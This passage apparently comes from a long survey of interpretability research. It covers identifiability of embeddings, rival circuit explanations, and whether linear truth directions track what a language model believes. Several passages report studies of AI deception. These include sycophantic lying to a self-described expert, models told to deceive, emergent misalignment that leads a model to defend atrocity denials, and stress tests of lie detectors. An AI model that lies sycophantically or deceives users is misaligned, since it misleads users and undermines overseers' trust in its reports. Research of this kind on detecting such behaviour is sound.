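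A model's outputs don't fully determine its embeddings. Doubling the first number in every embedding and halving the first number in every unembedding would leave all the products f(x) · g(y) unchanged, and therefore the probabilities too. The same is true of any invertible linear map, which may rotate, stretch or shear the embeddings, provided the unembeddings change to compensate. According to the linear identifiability theorem, embeddings that produce the same probabilities can differ only by such a map, as long as the model meets a diversity condition.

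The proof is short. For any two outputs y and y₀,

ln p(y | x) − ln p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)].

Suppose a second model, with embedding f′ and unembedding g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. Its right-hand side must then equal the first model's. Choosing M different outputs y gives M equations for the M numbers in f(x), and solving them gives

f(x) = A f′(x),

with the same matrix A for every input. The equations have a unique solution only if the M differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions. The diversity condition requires this, and requires the embeddings to span all M dimensions too. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that GPT-2 satisfies it easily, because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

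By the theorem, if a probe reads truth from the first model's embeddings along a direction w, then w · f(x) = (Aᵀw) · f′(x), so the direction Aᵀw gives exactly the same readings in the second model. Researchers might still fail to find that direction with a Procrustes rotation, because A can stretch the space as well as rotate it.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, extend the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition or have embeddings of different sizes. Outputs then fix only the part of each embedding that affects the outputs, and the rest can differ in any way. In one example, a model reads a text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" In some models, a linear probe on the embedding of the text alone can predict the answer. They prove that if one model has such a probe, and the probe relies only on the part of the embedding that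 affects outputs, then every model with the same outputs has one too.

If the question were instead "Is this statement true?", the recurring direction would separate the statements the model labels true from those it labels false, even on subjects where the model was lying. The direction therefore need not represent what the model believes.

### When outputs are only close

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs in practice. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

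KL = Σ p(y | x) · ln[p(y | x)/p′(y | x)],

averaged over inputs. It is zero only if the two models agree exactly. One might expect a tiny divergence to mean that the embeddings are almost linearly equivalent, but Nielsen and colleagues prove that they can be far from it.

The construction is easiest to picture when each embedding has two numbers. Each label is then an arrow from the centre of a page, and each image is a point close to its label's arrow. The second model assigns the same arrows to the labels in a different order, and each image moves with its label. Images keep the same angle to the correct arrow but have different neighbouring labels. Lengthening all the arrows makes both models more confident, so the probability they give to neighbouring labels shrinks towards zero. In a simulation, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the arrows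 grew from length 3 to length 18. The average canonical correlation between their embeddings, which would be 1 if they were linearly equivalent, never rose above 0.001.

This can happen because the KL divergence weights each output by its probability, so changes among improbable outputs barely affect it. But embeddings depend on the ratios between all the probabilities, however small. After "The capital of France is", two language models might both give "Paris" a probability of 99.99%, with "Lyon" as the runner-up in one and "banana" in the other. Their predictions would be almost equally good, but the runner-up affects the embedding each model has to give the sentence.

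Nielsen and colleagues also found reordered neighbours in real classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one training run the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the average canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. However, their outputs differed more than those of any simulated pair, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The example therefore shows that classifiers that perform equally well can differ internally, but not that classifiers with nearly identical outputs can. Each embedding also had only two dimensions, and fitting ten classes into so little space may have made reordering more likely.

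Under a stricter measure of closeness, models that are close enough must have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on log-probabilities, in which improbable labels count too. If the distance between two models is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for the CIFAR-10 models, whose distance was about 1.55, and it would be 0.0005 for a model with 1,000 dimensions.

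Larger networks may come closer to meeting it. The same researchers trained small classifiers on points in a plane, with 20 random seeds at each of five widths. Wider networks were closer together on the new distance, had more similar representations, and varied less from seed to seed. This gives some support to the idea that large models converge, but the task was very simple and the theorem doesn't explain why width helps.

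### Matching the scores instead of the probabilities

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced this distance with a simpler one. A model's logits are its scores f(x) · g(y) before it converts them to probabilities. If u(x) and u′(x) are two models' lists of logits, each shifted so that its average is zero, the squared distance is

d² = average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖².

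They prove that the average canonical correlation between the embeddings is at least

1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the least variable of the M directions in which they vary. Even a high average could hide the loss of one important direction. With 1,000 dimensions, 999 perfect correlations and one of zero would average 0.999. A separate theorem deals with this by covering single concepts. If a linear probe can read a concept from one model, the error of the best linear probe on the other is at most a constant times d², and the constant depends on the concept.

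The paper also shows how little a small KL divergence guarantees. If neither model ever gives an output a probability below τ, then

d² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) · KL.

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens must give some token a probability of 1/50,000 or less, so τ can be at most 1/50,000. Even at that value, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 23 million, so a divergence of 0.0001 would guarantee only that d² is below about 2,300.

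An experiment on distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, suggests that the difference matters in practice. The teacher classified images of birds into 33 classes with 91% accuracy. The researchers had also trained it so that a linear probe could read an attribute of each bird, such as its crest colour, with 92% accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of linear probes for attributes |
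|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Students trained to minimise the KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Students trained to match the logits (two versions) | 92% | 72% and 75% |

Guessing would score about 3% on attributes. The students trained on the KL divergence therefore matched the teacher's classifications but lost almost all the attribute information that the probe could recover from the teacher. If language models behave the same way, a distilled model could answer much as its teacher does, but a truth probe that worked on the teacher's last layer could fail on the distilled model even after the probe was retrained. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested this on language models.

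These theorems cover only the last representation before the output. Nielsen and colleagues describe the same question for earlier layers as an open problem. This is a serious gap for a law about belief, because two networks can reach equivalent last layers by different intermediate steps, and researchers usually look for truth directions in the middle of a model. The last layer can also lack information that the model needs later, as it did in Shai and colleagues' RRXOR experiment.

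If middle layers do recur, something other than the outputs must explain it. The 2026 paper suggests that early training may be one source of the similarity researchers have observed. That would support the optimists' view that training produces shared structure, but the recurrence would then depend on how developers train their models.

### Counting the explanations of one network

A developer who can't rely on outputs has to look inside each model, and may then find more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively, to see whether only one explanation met interpretability's own criteria.

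Some researchers start by finding a circuit and then work out what its parts compute. They judge the circuit partly by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the whole model:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and model agree)/(all inputs tested).

Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and use causal abstraction to look for it in the activations. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to states of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match of this kind doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Researchers have to add an alignment, which assigns a separate part of the network to each variable.

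They test an alignment with interchange interventions. Take XOR, the task in the main example, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Suppose the network is processing A = 1, B = 0. The researcher takes the neurons that supposedly represent "A or B" and gives them the activations they have when both inputs are 0. In the algorithm, the same swap makes "A or B" false and changes the output from 1 to 0. If the network's output also changes to 0, the two agree on this pair of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all such pairs on which they agree:

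IIA = (pairs with the same output from network and algorithm)/(all pairs).

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They enumerated its circuits and found 85 with zero error. On average, a circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates in 535.8 ways consistent with their activations, for a total of more than 45,000 labellings. They also tested the network against candidate algorithms. They tried only two, but both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. In a second network of the same shape, they tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain complexity, and four aligned perfectly.

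These counts somewhat overstate the number of real rivals. For one circuit in the second network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations. Some differ only in whether a neuron computes "P or Q" or just "P", where Q is true only when P is. These interpretations give the same result on every input the network can receive. Others differ more seriously, in which intermediate facts the network computes. If one perfectly aligned algorithm contains a variable for "A or B" and another does not, IIA can't determine whether the network represents "A or B".

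### Maps that fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched each variable to particular neurons. Most researchers now allow a variable to be spread across many neurons, and first gather it into a few coordinates, usually with a rotation like Grant's. However, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to these coordinates to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is far too easy to pass without such a restriction, because if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof mainly assumes that each layer gives different inputs different activations and that, for each output, every layer has some activation that can produce it. The activation then always reveals which input the network received, so a flexible enough map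 can work like a lookup table that finds what the algorithm would do and supplies an activation that produces the same answer.

They tested this on Pythia models with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. With a non-linear map, it aligned perfectly even with models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. With linear maps, alignment became nearly perfect only after training, rising roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

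A definition of interpretation can be too broad in another way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats an interpretation as an abstraction of a circuit, and notes that every circuit is then an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

Requiring linear maps removes much of the problem, but only if models represent the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports the requirement on the grounds that later parts of a system can easily use information that a linear map can read. When the paper appeared, nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although there were examples in small networks. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps are more trustworthy, but say they cannot justify it formally.

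Their results also suggest a test that doesn't assume linearity. When they evaluated the non-linear map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. A map that had found how the model represents name order should still work on new names, but a lookup table would have no entries for them.

### Larger models and stricter criteria

Méloux and colleagues found more circuit interpretations as their networks grew. When they increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000. The networks in their XOR experiments were tiny, but they argue that anyone who expects the multiple interpretations to disappear in larger models should show why. The number did fall as a network had to learn more logic gates at once, up to about four, so a model with many tasks may have less room for alternatives.

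GPT-2 performs many tasks, but in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) still found very different circuits for one of them. They used the same kind of sentence about two people and searched for circuits that could choose the right name with every other connection switched off. After each search, they penalised connections that an earlier circuit had used. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, about 4% of those in the two circuits combined. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

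Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism is responsible for the task, but those 11 connections alone were enough to choose the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them were enough for 86.7% accuracy. Without those three, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy unless the researchers split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. But within a single group, a circuit could succeed by always picking the name in the same position. The results fit Bayat Makou and colleagues' findings about copying, where searches returned different lists of connections around a more stable core.

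The test was also lenient, since a circuit only had to give the right name a higher probability than the other name. Chen and colleagues used a different search method to compare this test with a stricter one, in which the circuit had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every token. The smallest overlap between two circuits was 6% under the lenient test and 34% under the stricter one. Stricter criteria can considerably reduce the range of circuits that pass, but still leave more than one.

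Criteria for choosing among explanations can also rule out all of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested whether circuits were consistent (the same parts recur across examples of a task) and specific (removing them harms that task more than others). Circuits made of whole components met only the first criterion, and circuits made of individual neurons met only the second. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, because it would be strange to reject one for having one more neuron than a completely different explanation.

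### Which rivals matter for a claim about belief

Some researchers reply that explanations don't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues give an example from interpretability. Critics of one method warned that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Defenders replied that the method's explanations still allowed researchers to predict and control the model.

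Whether this reply helps a law about belief depends on what the rival explanations disagree about. Suppose several circuits in one model can each mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true in the residual stream, and the rest of the model uses the mark in the same way whichever circuit produced it. A representationalist can accept all of these circuits because the state keeps its role, much as it would if different models realised it differently. The candidate law could still hold if M were the mark, but it would fail if M were one of the circuits, since the model could have the belief without using that circuit.

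The choice between rival explanations matters more when they disagree on content, such as whether a direction marks what the model takes to be true or only what most writers would affirm. A developer who only wants to steer the model in similar situations may not need to choose if both explanations support equally successful steering. But a developer building a lie detector does need to choose, because the two explanations have different implications for true sentences that few people believe.

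Further criteria help most with this problem, especially tests on new inputs. XOR has only four possible inputs, so once two algorithms agree on every interchange between those inputs, there is nothing left to test. Language has an unlimited number of sentences, so researchers can choose ones for which the rival explanations predict different results.

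## Whether a truth direction holds across subjects and models

Truth directions are the most developed candidate for a law linking an internal state to a belief, but such a law could fail in at least three ways. Truth might be decodable in every model but lie along a different direction for each subject. One direction might work for all subjects in one model but have no counterpart in another. Even if the same pattern held across subjects and models, the direction might represent something other than what a model believes.

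### From a classifier to a pair of directions

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's activations. The sentences were simple statements on six topics, such as cities and animals. Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without labels by searching for one that gives a sentence and its negation opposite answers. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the sentences, which cast doubt on whether the classifiers had detected truth.

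Marks and Tegmark answered some of that doubt with evidence that true and false statements separate along a straight line, and that a direction fitted to one kind of statement often works on another. But directions fitted only to affirmative statements could fail on negated ones. In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this by proposing that truth occupies two dimensions. One is a general direction, with true statements at the same end whether they are affirmative or negated. The other is a polarity direction, with affirmative true statements at one end and negated true statements at the other.

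In an invented example, each activation has just two numbers, one for each direction:

| Sentence | General | Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | 1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 |

A probe trained on the affirmative sentences would find the direction (1, 2). It scores "Paris is in France" at (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 5 and "Paris is in Spain" at −5. But it scores "Paris is not in Spain" at −3 and "Paris is not in France" at 3, so it scores the false negated sentence above the true one. Researchers can recover the general direction by subtracting the false sentence's vector from the true one's for each kind of sentence and adding the results: (2, 4) + (2, −4) = (4, 0).

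*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The paper measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed direction gives 0. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

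*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows that the polarity direction dominates only early in processing. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4. It misclassified nearly all the negated sentences between layers 4 and 10, but classified them correctly by the middle layers. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction accounted for about a third of the variation related to truth. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. A law that specified layer 12 would therefore describe a temporary stage of processing.

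### Whether truth can be decoded in each model

A probe can score well because true and false sentences use different words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked Marks and Tegmark's results by training classifiers only on the words and letter sequences in each statement. These classifiers did little better than guessing on most of the datasets, but they were 97% to 99% accurate on statements that compare two numbers, because the words for the numbers are enough to predict the answer.

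Transfer between datasets is better evidence, because wording cues in one dataset rarely help with another. Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean, while Garg's wording classifier scored 49%. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on both affirmative and negated statements about cities were 96% accurate on negated translation statements in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 99% accurate in the 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained only on affirmative statements about cities were 75% accurate on negated ones in the smaller model and 37% accurate in the larger. The probes were therefore detecting more than wording, but they were reliable only when the training set was varied.

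In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still represent the difference between true and false statements when the wording changes. They tested ten models from four families on statements altered with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and machine translation. They also trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score from these probes can't be due to a failure to transfer. In general, the lower the probability a model assigned to the new wording, the harder it was to separate true statements from false ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the decline was about as steep for questions that the model answered correctly in their usual form.

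Negation was an exception, because Haller and colleagues' non-linear probe still separated true statements from false ones when they were negated. This suggests that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the trained classifiers and not from a lack of information in the activations.

These results mean that the conditions K in the candidate law would have to include ordinary wording. This restriction is reasonable and may not count against the law, because a model given a badly garbled sentence may have no definite view of it, in which case a weak reading is correct.

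Probes also seem to work better on facts the model knows. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini trained a linear probe on 45 pairs of statements about common facts that the model could reproduce, and it scored 0.989. The same kind of probe scored 0.854 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts. The model could complete only 32% of a sample of those facts correctly. Across 14 models, scores on CounterFact ranged from 0.644 to 0.903. There is therefore good evidence that truth can be decoded in each model, provided that the wording is normal and the model knows the subject. The dependence on knowledge is encouraging for a law about belief, because a probe that reads a model's own view should do badly where the model has none.

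### One direction for every subject

Researchers have disagreed about whether a model has one truth direction or many. Some found that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, while others found that probes trained on more than 40 datasets worked well on new ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both findings can be correct. It proposes that a model contains some directions that separate true from false in nearly every domain, some that do so in only one, and others in between.

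Most of the tests used Llama-3.3-70B, with five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. The "true" ethical statements describe acts that people generally consider right. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four.

The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of only about 0.55 on each. To produce sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. For the other kind, called expectation-inverted, the prompt asked for the statements of a dishonest person, so false statements met the user's expectations and true ones counted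 as lies. However, a probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each as the best probe trained on a single domain.

The joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a law about belief than it might seem. Under these labels, the same true statement counts as honest in ordinary text but as a lie when the user has asked for falsehoods. A probe that classifies both cases correctly must respond at least partly to whether a statement suits the situation, not only to whether it is literally true.

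The joint direction might also combine several unrelated ones. Suppose true statements about geography sit at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while true statements about chemistry sit at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). A probe along (1, 1) gives true statements a score of 1 and false ones −1 in both subjects, even though the model has no shared marker for truth. Ying and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason a general direction can exist without affecting what the model does.

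To look for both shared and domain-specific truth directions, the researchers trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first direction was at least 85% accurate in every domain. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that were accurate in one domain and close to chance elsewhere. In a separate test, they erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, and probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own domains. A model evidently carries this information in several forms, so a low reading along one truth direction doesn't show that the model fails to represent a statement as true.

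The angle between two probes turns out to be a poor guide to whether one will work in the other's domain. The activations in this study had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all of their variation lay in fewer than 100. Two probes can differ greatly along the remaining dimensions and still sort statements in the same way. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine similarity of two probes a and b by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

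cosΣ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

Two invented probes, a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between the two, the similarity weighted by the variance of the activations is 0.998. Across pairs of domains, weighted similarity predicted probe transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity.

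This fit is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe is nearly perfect on those statements, any probe that correlates closely with it must also do well. The calculation also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so a developer can use it to explain why a probe failed to transfer, but not to predict whether a probe will miss a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of.

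Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, can change how these domains relate. Probes for the four non-ethical kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the assistant version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. A developer who tests a truth probe on a base model therefore cannot assume that it will detect the assistant's sycophantic lying equally well.

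Ying and colleagues also steered the 8-billion-parameter model along some of these directions as it answered factual questions. The domain-specific directions raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5% on average, but the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The effects are small, and directions fitted to facts have an advantage in a test with only factual questions.

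A direction can also fail within a single subject when the task gets harder. Poulis and colleagues trained one probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". It scored 0.57 on similar statements with five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The activations contained some information about the harder statements, but not along the direction that worked for the easier ones. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the harder questions, so some of the weak results may have occurred because a model had not worked out the answer.

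Instructions also changed the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction was almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone. Ordinary cosines can mislead, but in some layers probes trained without the question also became much less accurate when it was present. Differently worded questions produced similar directions, and adding a question improved some kinds of transfer. A probe trained on sums with two operations worked poorly on facts about cities when there was no question, but scored 0.96 when there was one. One explanation is that a model doesn't fully judge whether a sentence is true until it is asked. In Chalmers's terms, the question would turn a dispositional belief into an occurrent judgement, and the law would need to specify that the model had been asked.

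The evidence therefore supports a truth direction that covers many kinds of ordinary statement within a model, but not one that researchers could find in one domain and rely on in all the others.

### The same arrangement in different models

Truth directions can't be compared directly between models because each model has different coordinates, but the angles between directions within each model can be compared. Vicidomini compared these angles across 14 open models from six families, all with fewer than four billion parameters. The test used pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each of 33 relations, including mother tongue, manufacturer and continent, Vicidomini found the direction along which the paired sentences differed most. This gives 528 angles per model, one for each pair of relations. One can then check whether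 a pattern in one model also appears in the others, such as the directions for "mother tongue" and "official language" being close together and both far from "continent".

The correlation between two models' sets of angles was positive for all 91 pairs of models. Vicidomini then allowed for measurement error by dividing each correlation by

√(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ show how well each model's angles agree with themselves when measured on different samples of sentences. If these are 0.80 and 0.90, even two models with identical arrangements would correlate at only about 0.85, so an observed correlation of 0.68 becomes 0.80. The corrected figures averaged 0.798 and ranged from 0.488 to 0.983. They were somewhat higher within families (0.861) than between them (0.786). The comparison left out relations on which either model's direction scored below 0.6, since a direction fitted to facts that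 a model doesn't know is mostly noise.

The agreement averaged only 0.027 in an early layer, so the words in the sentences don't seem to explain it. Vicidomini adds that the arrangement is absent before the first layer, but that was inevitable because all the measurements come from the last token, which is the same full stop in every sentence.

This is the best evidence so far that something related to truth recurs across independently developed models. But the arrangement might reflect the subject matter of the relations rather than truth. "Mother tongue" and "official language" both have languages as answers, and the model's attention heads may have copied information about the named language to the full stop. A useful control would be to repeat the analysis with pairs of false answers. If the same arrangement appeared, it would have little to do with truth. The sentences also come from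 a single dataset of simple facts, and nobody has yet shown that the arrangement extends to larger models.

Post-training changed the arrangement more in Gemma-2-2B than in Qwen2.5-3B. The base and instruction-tuned versions agreed at 0.882 for Gemma and 0.983 for Qwen. The instruction-tuned Gemma also had the lowest average agreement with the other models, at 0.670. Vicidomini does not explain the difference.

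In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across models. They scored each head by how well a probe on its output could distinguish answers that fitted a supplied text or image from answers that did not, so the scores measure faithfulness to a source more than knowledge of the world. Scores for language models that had been further trained to handle images correlated with those of the original models at 0.77 to 0.98. Scores for two unrelated models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, correlated at only 0.04 to 0.08.

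Neither result is much evidence for or against a general law. The heads' weights barely changed during the further training, so the related models are no more independent of each other than Kim's samples of jadeite. The low figure for unrelated models is hard to interpret because the comparison paired heads by layer and number, and head numbers are arbitrary. When Choi and colleagues rotated one model's probes to fit the other's, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31, but they still paired the heads in the same way.

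### What the label "true" may track

Researchers usually train truth probes on settled facts, where truth, common opinion, expectation and belief all coincide. Other cases can separate them:

| Case | True | Commonly said | Expected in context | Believed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France" in plain text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A popular misconception that the model can correct | No | Yes | Varies | No |
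| A falsehood from a model told to play a liar | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A false claim implanted by training | No | Only in the added documents | Varies | Probably |

Testing a probe on common misconceptions can show whether it tracks popular opinion rather than truth. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's truth direction scored 0.795 on CounterFact but 0.656 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular mistakes. The direction might partly track what people commonly say, or the model might share those mistakes because it is small. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test the direction on misconceptions that the model reliably corrects when asked.

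The evidence is mixed on whether truth probes track what a model is expected to say. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to answer as historical figures. The models adopted the right identity 98% of the time, but the probe's scores for false claims that the figures would have believed moved only about 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. This suggests that the probe wasn't simply following what the character was supposed to say. But Ying and colleagues cite an experiment by Long and colleagues in which models were explicitly told to deceive, and the probes followed the instructed answer rather than the facts.

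Training a model to believe false claims should show whether a truth probe tracks truth or the model's beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted such claims by training models on invented documents, and their probes often classified the claims as true, as they should if they track belief. But a direction that tracked only which claims were presented as true in the training text would give the same result, because the documents asserted those claims. On multiple-choice questions, the probes gave high scores to the false answers even in the original model, which had not been trained on the documents. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the probes may work less well on such questions.

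A direct test needs a measure of belief that doesn't depend on the probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and checks consistency by sampling five answers to each question. The researchers want to know whether a probe can recover knowledge that the model contradicts in role-play, so they discard every question the model gets wrong. Belief and truth agree on all the remaining questions, so a probe that tracked only truth would do as well as one that tracked belief.

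Questions a model gets wrong could show whether a truth direction tracks the facts or the model's beliefs. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) comes closer to using such questions by training probes on ordinary true and false statements and applying them to a model's own answers. The probes' readings sometimes differed from whether an answer was correct, but they helped predict whether the model would take the answer back. Such differences would be unexpected if the probes tracked only the facts, so this is some evidence that truth directions carry information about what a model believes.

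## Whether the reading survives changes of context and drives action

Researchers usually test truth directions on short prompts, but a developer would want to read a model's beliefs during long conversations and while it works as an agent. A law about belief can help with that only if the internal state M keeps its meaning as the context grows and affects what the model does.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

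Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a truth-like direction keeps its meaning in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and made "yes" correct as often as "no". They gave the model each question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and recorded the activations at the answer token. They then used a linear classifier to find the direction that best separated factual from non-factual answers.

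If φ(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q along this direction, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where the sum runs over all the questions. A negative margin means that the non-factual answers score higher overall.

In a preliminary test, the researchers told Gemma it was "opposite day" and it should reverse all its answers, then showed it two examples. On new questions, the margin became negative. The direction had evidently tracked the appropriate answer, which in ordinary prompts is also the factual one. The researchers therefore refitted the classifier on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelling the answers by the facts in both. The new direction still tracked the facts under the opposite-day instruction.

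They then put longer conversations before the questions. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers replayed the transcripts as if Gemma had taken part in these conversations, though it had not. By the end, the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation was negative even along the refitted direction, while the margin for generic questions had barely changed. Gemma's answers followed the same pattern. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on generic questions.

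The reversal was similar when Gemma produced its own side of the consciousness conversation. When the transcript showed two copies of a model arguing about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras undid much, but not all, of the reversal. Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly moved after Gemma had apparently written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. The 12-billion-parameter version also showed reversals, but the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

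These results come from a small number of conversations, some of them deliberately extreme. They are still a serious problem for a law that identifies M with a fixed direction, because the same reading can indicate opposite answers at different points in one conversation.

### Changed belief, role-play or a mislabelled direction

Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma was playing a role than that the conversation changed what it believed about chakras. Its answers and activations changed together, which fits a change in belief, but they reversed every time another speaker took over, and a belief would not normally do that. Role-playing would also explain why stories had less effect, since a model that writes a story is its author rather than one of its characters.

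However, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that playing historical figures barely changed a model's truth-probe scores. The two studies used different models and measurements. The other study tested yes/no answers in the model's own voice, while the role-playing study tested whole statements in the user's turn. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* points out that the model might never have made those statements itself. But the role-playing results hardly changed when the researchers moved the statements into the model's turn, so that can't fully explain the difference.

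The role-playing study also included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, in this case bad medical advice, makes a model malicious much more generally. In Llama 3.3 70B, this training moved the scores for false claims such as denials of historical atrocities 28% of the way towards the average for true statements, compared with 5% for models trained to play historical figures. When challenged, the misaligned model defended its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the models playing historical figures. It also reasoned from those claims 82% of the time, compared with 35%.

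This looks more like a change of belief, but a more intensive kind of character training complicates the comparison. Models trained this way defended their characters' false beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time, although their probe scores moved only 12% of the way. They defended their false claims slightly more often than the misaligned model did and reasoned from them less often, but their probe scores moved less than half as far. The comparison is rough because the claims were different, but it shows that anyone proposing a law would need to specify whether behaviour or probe scores determine what a model believes.

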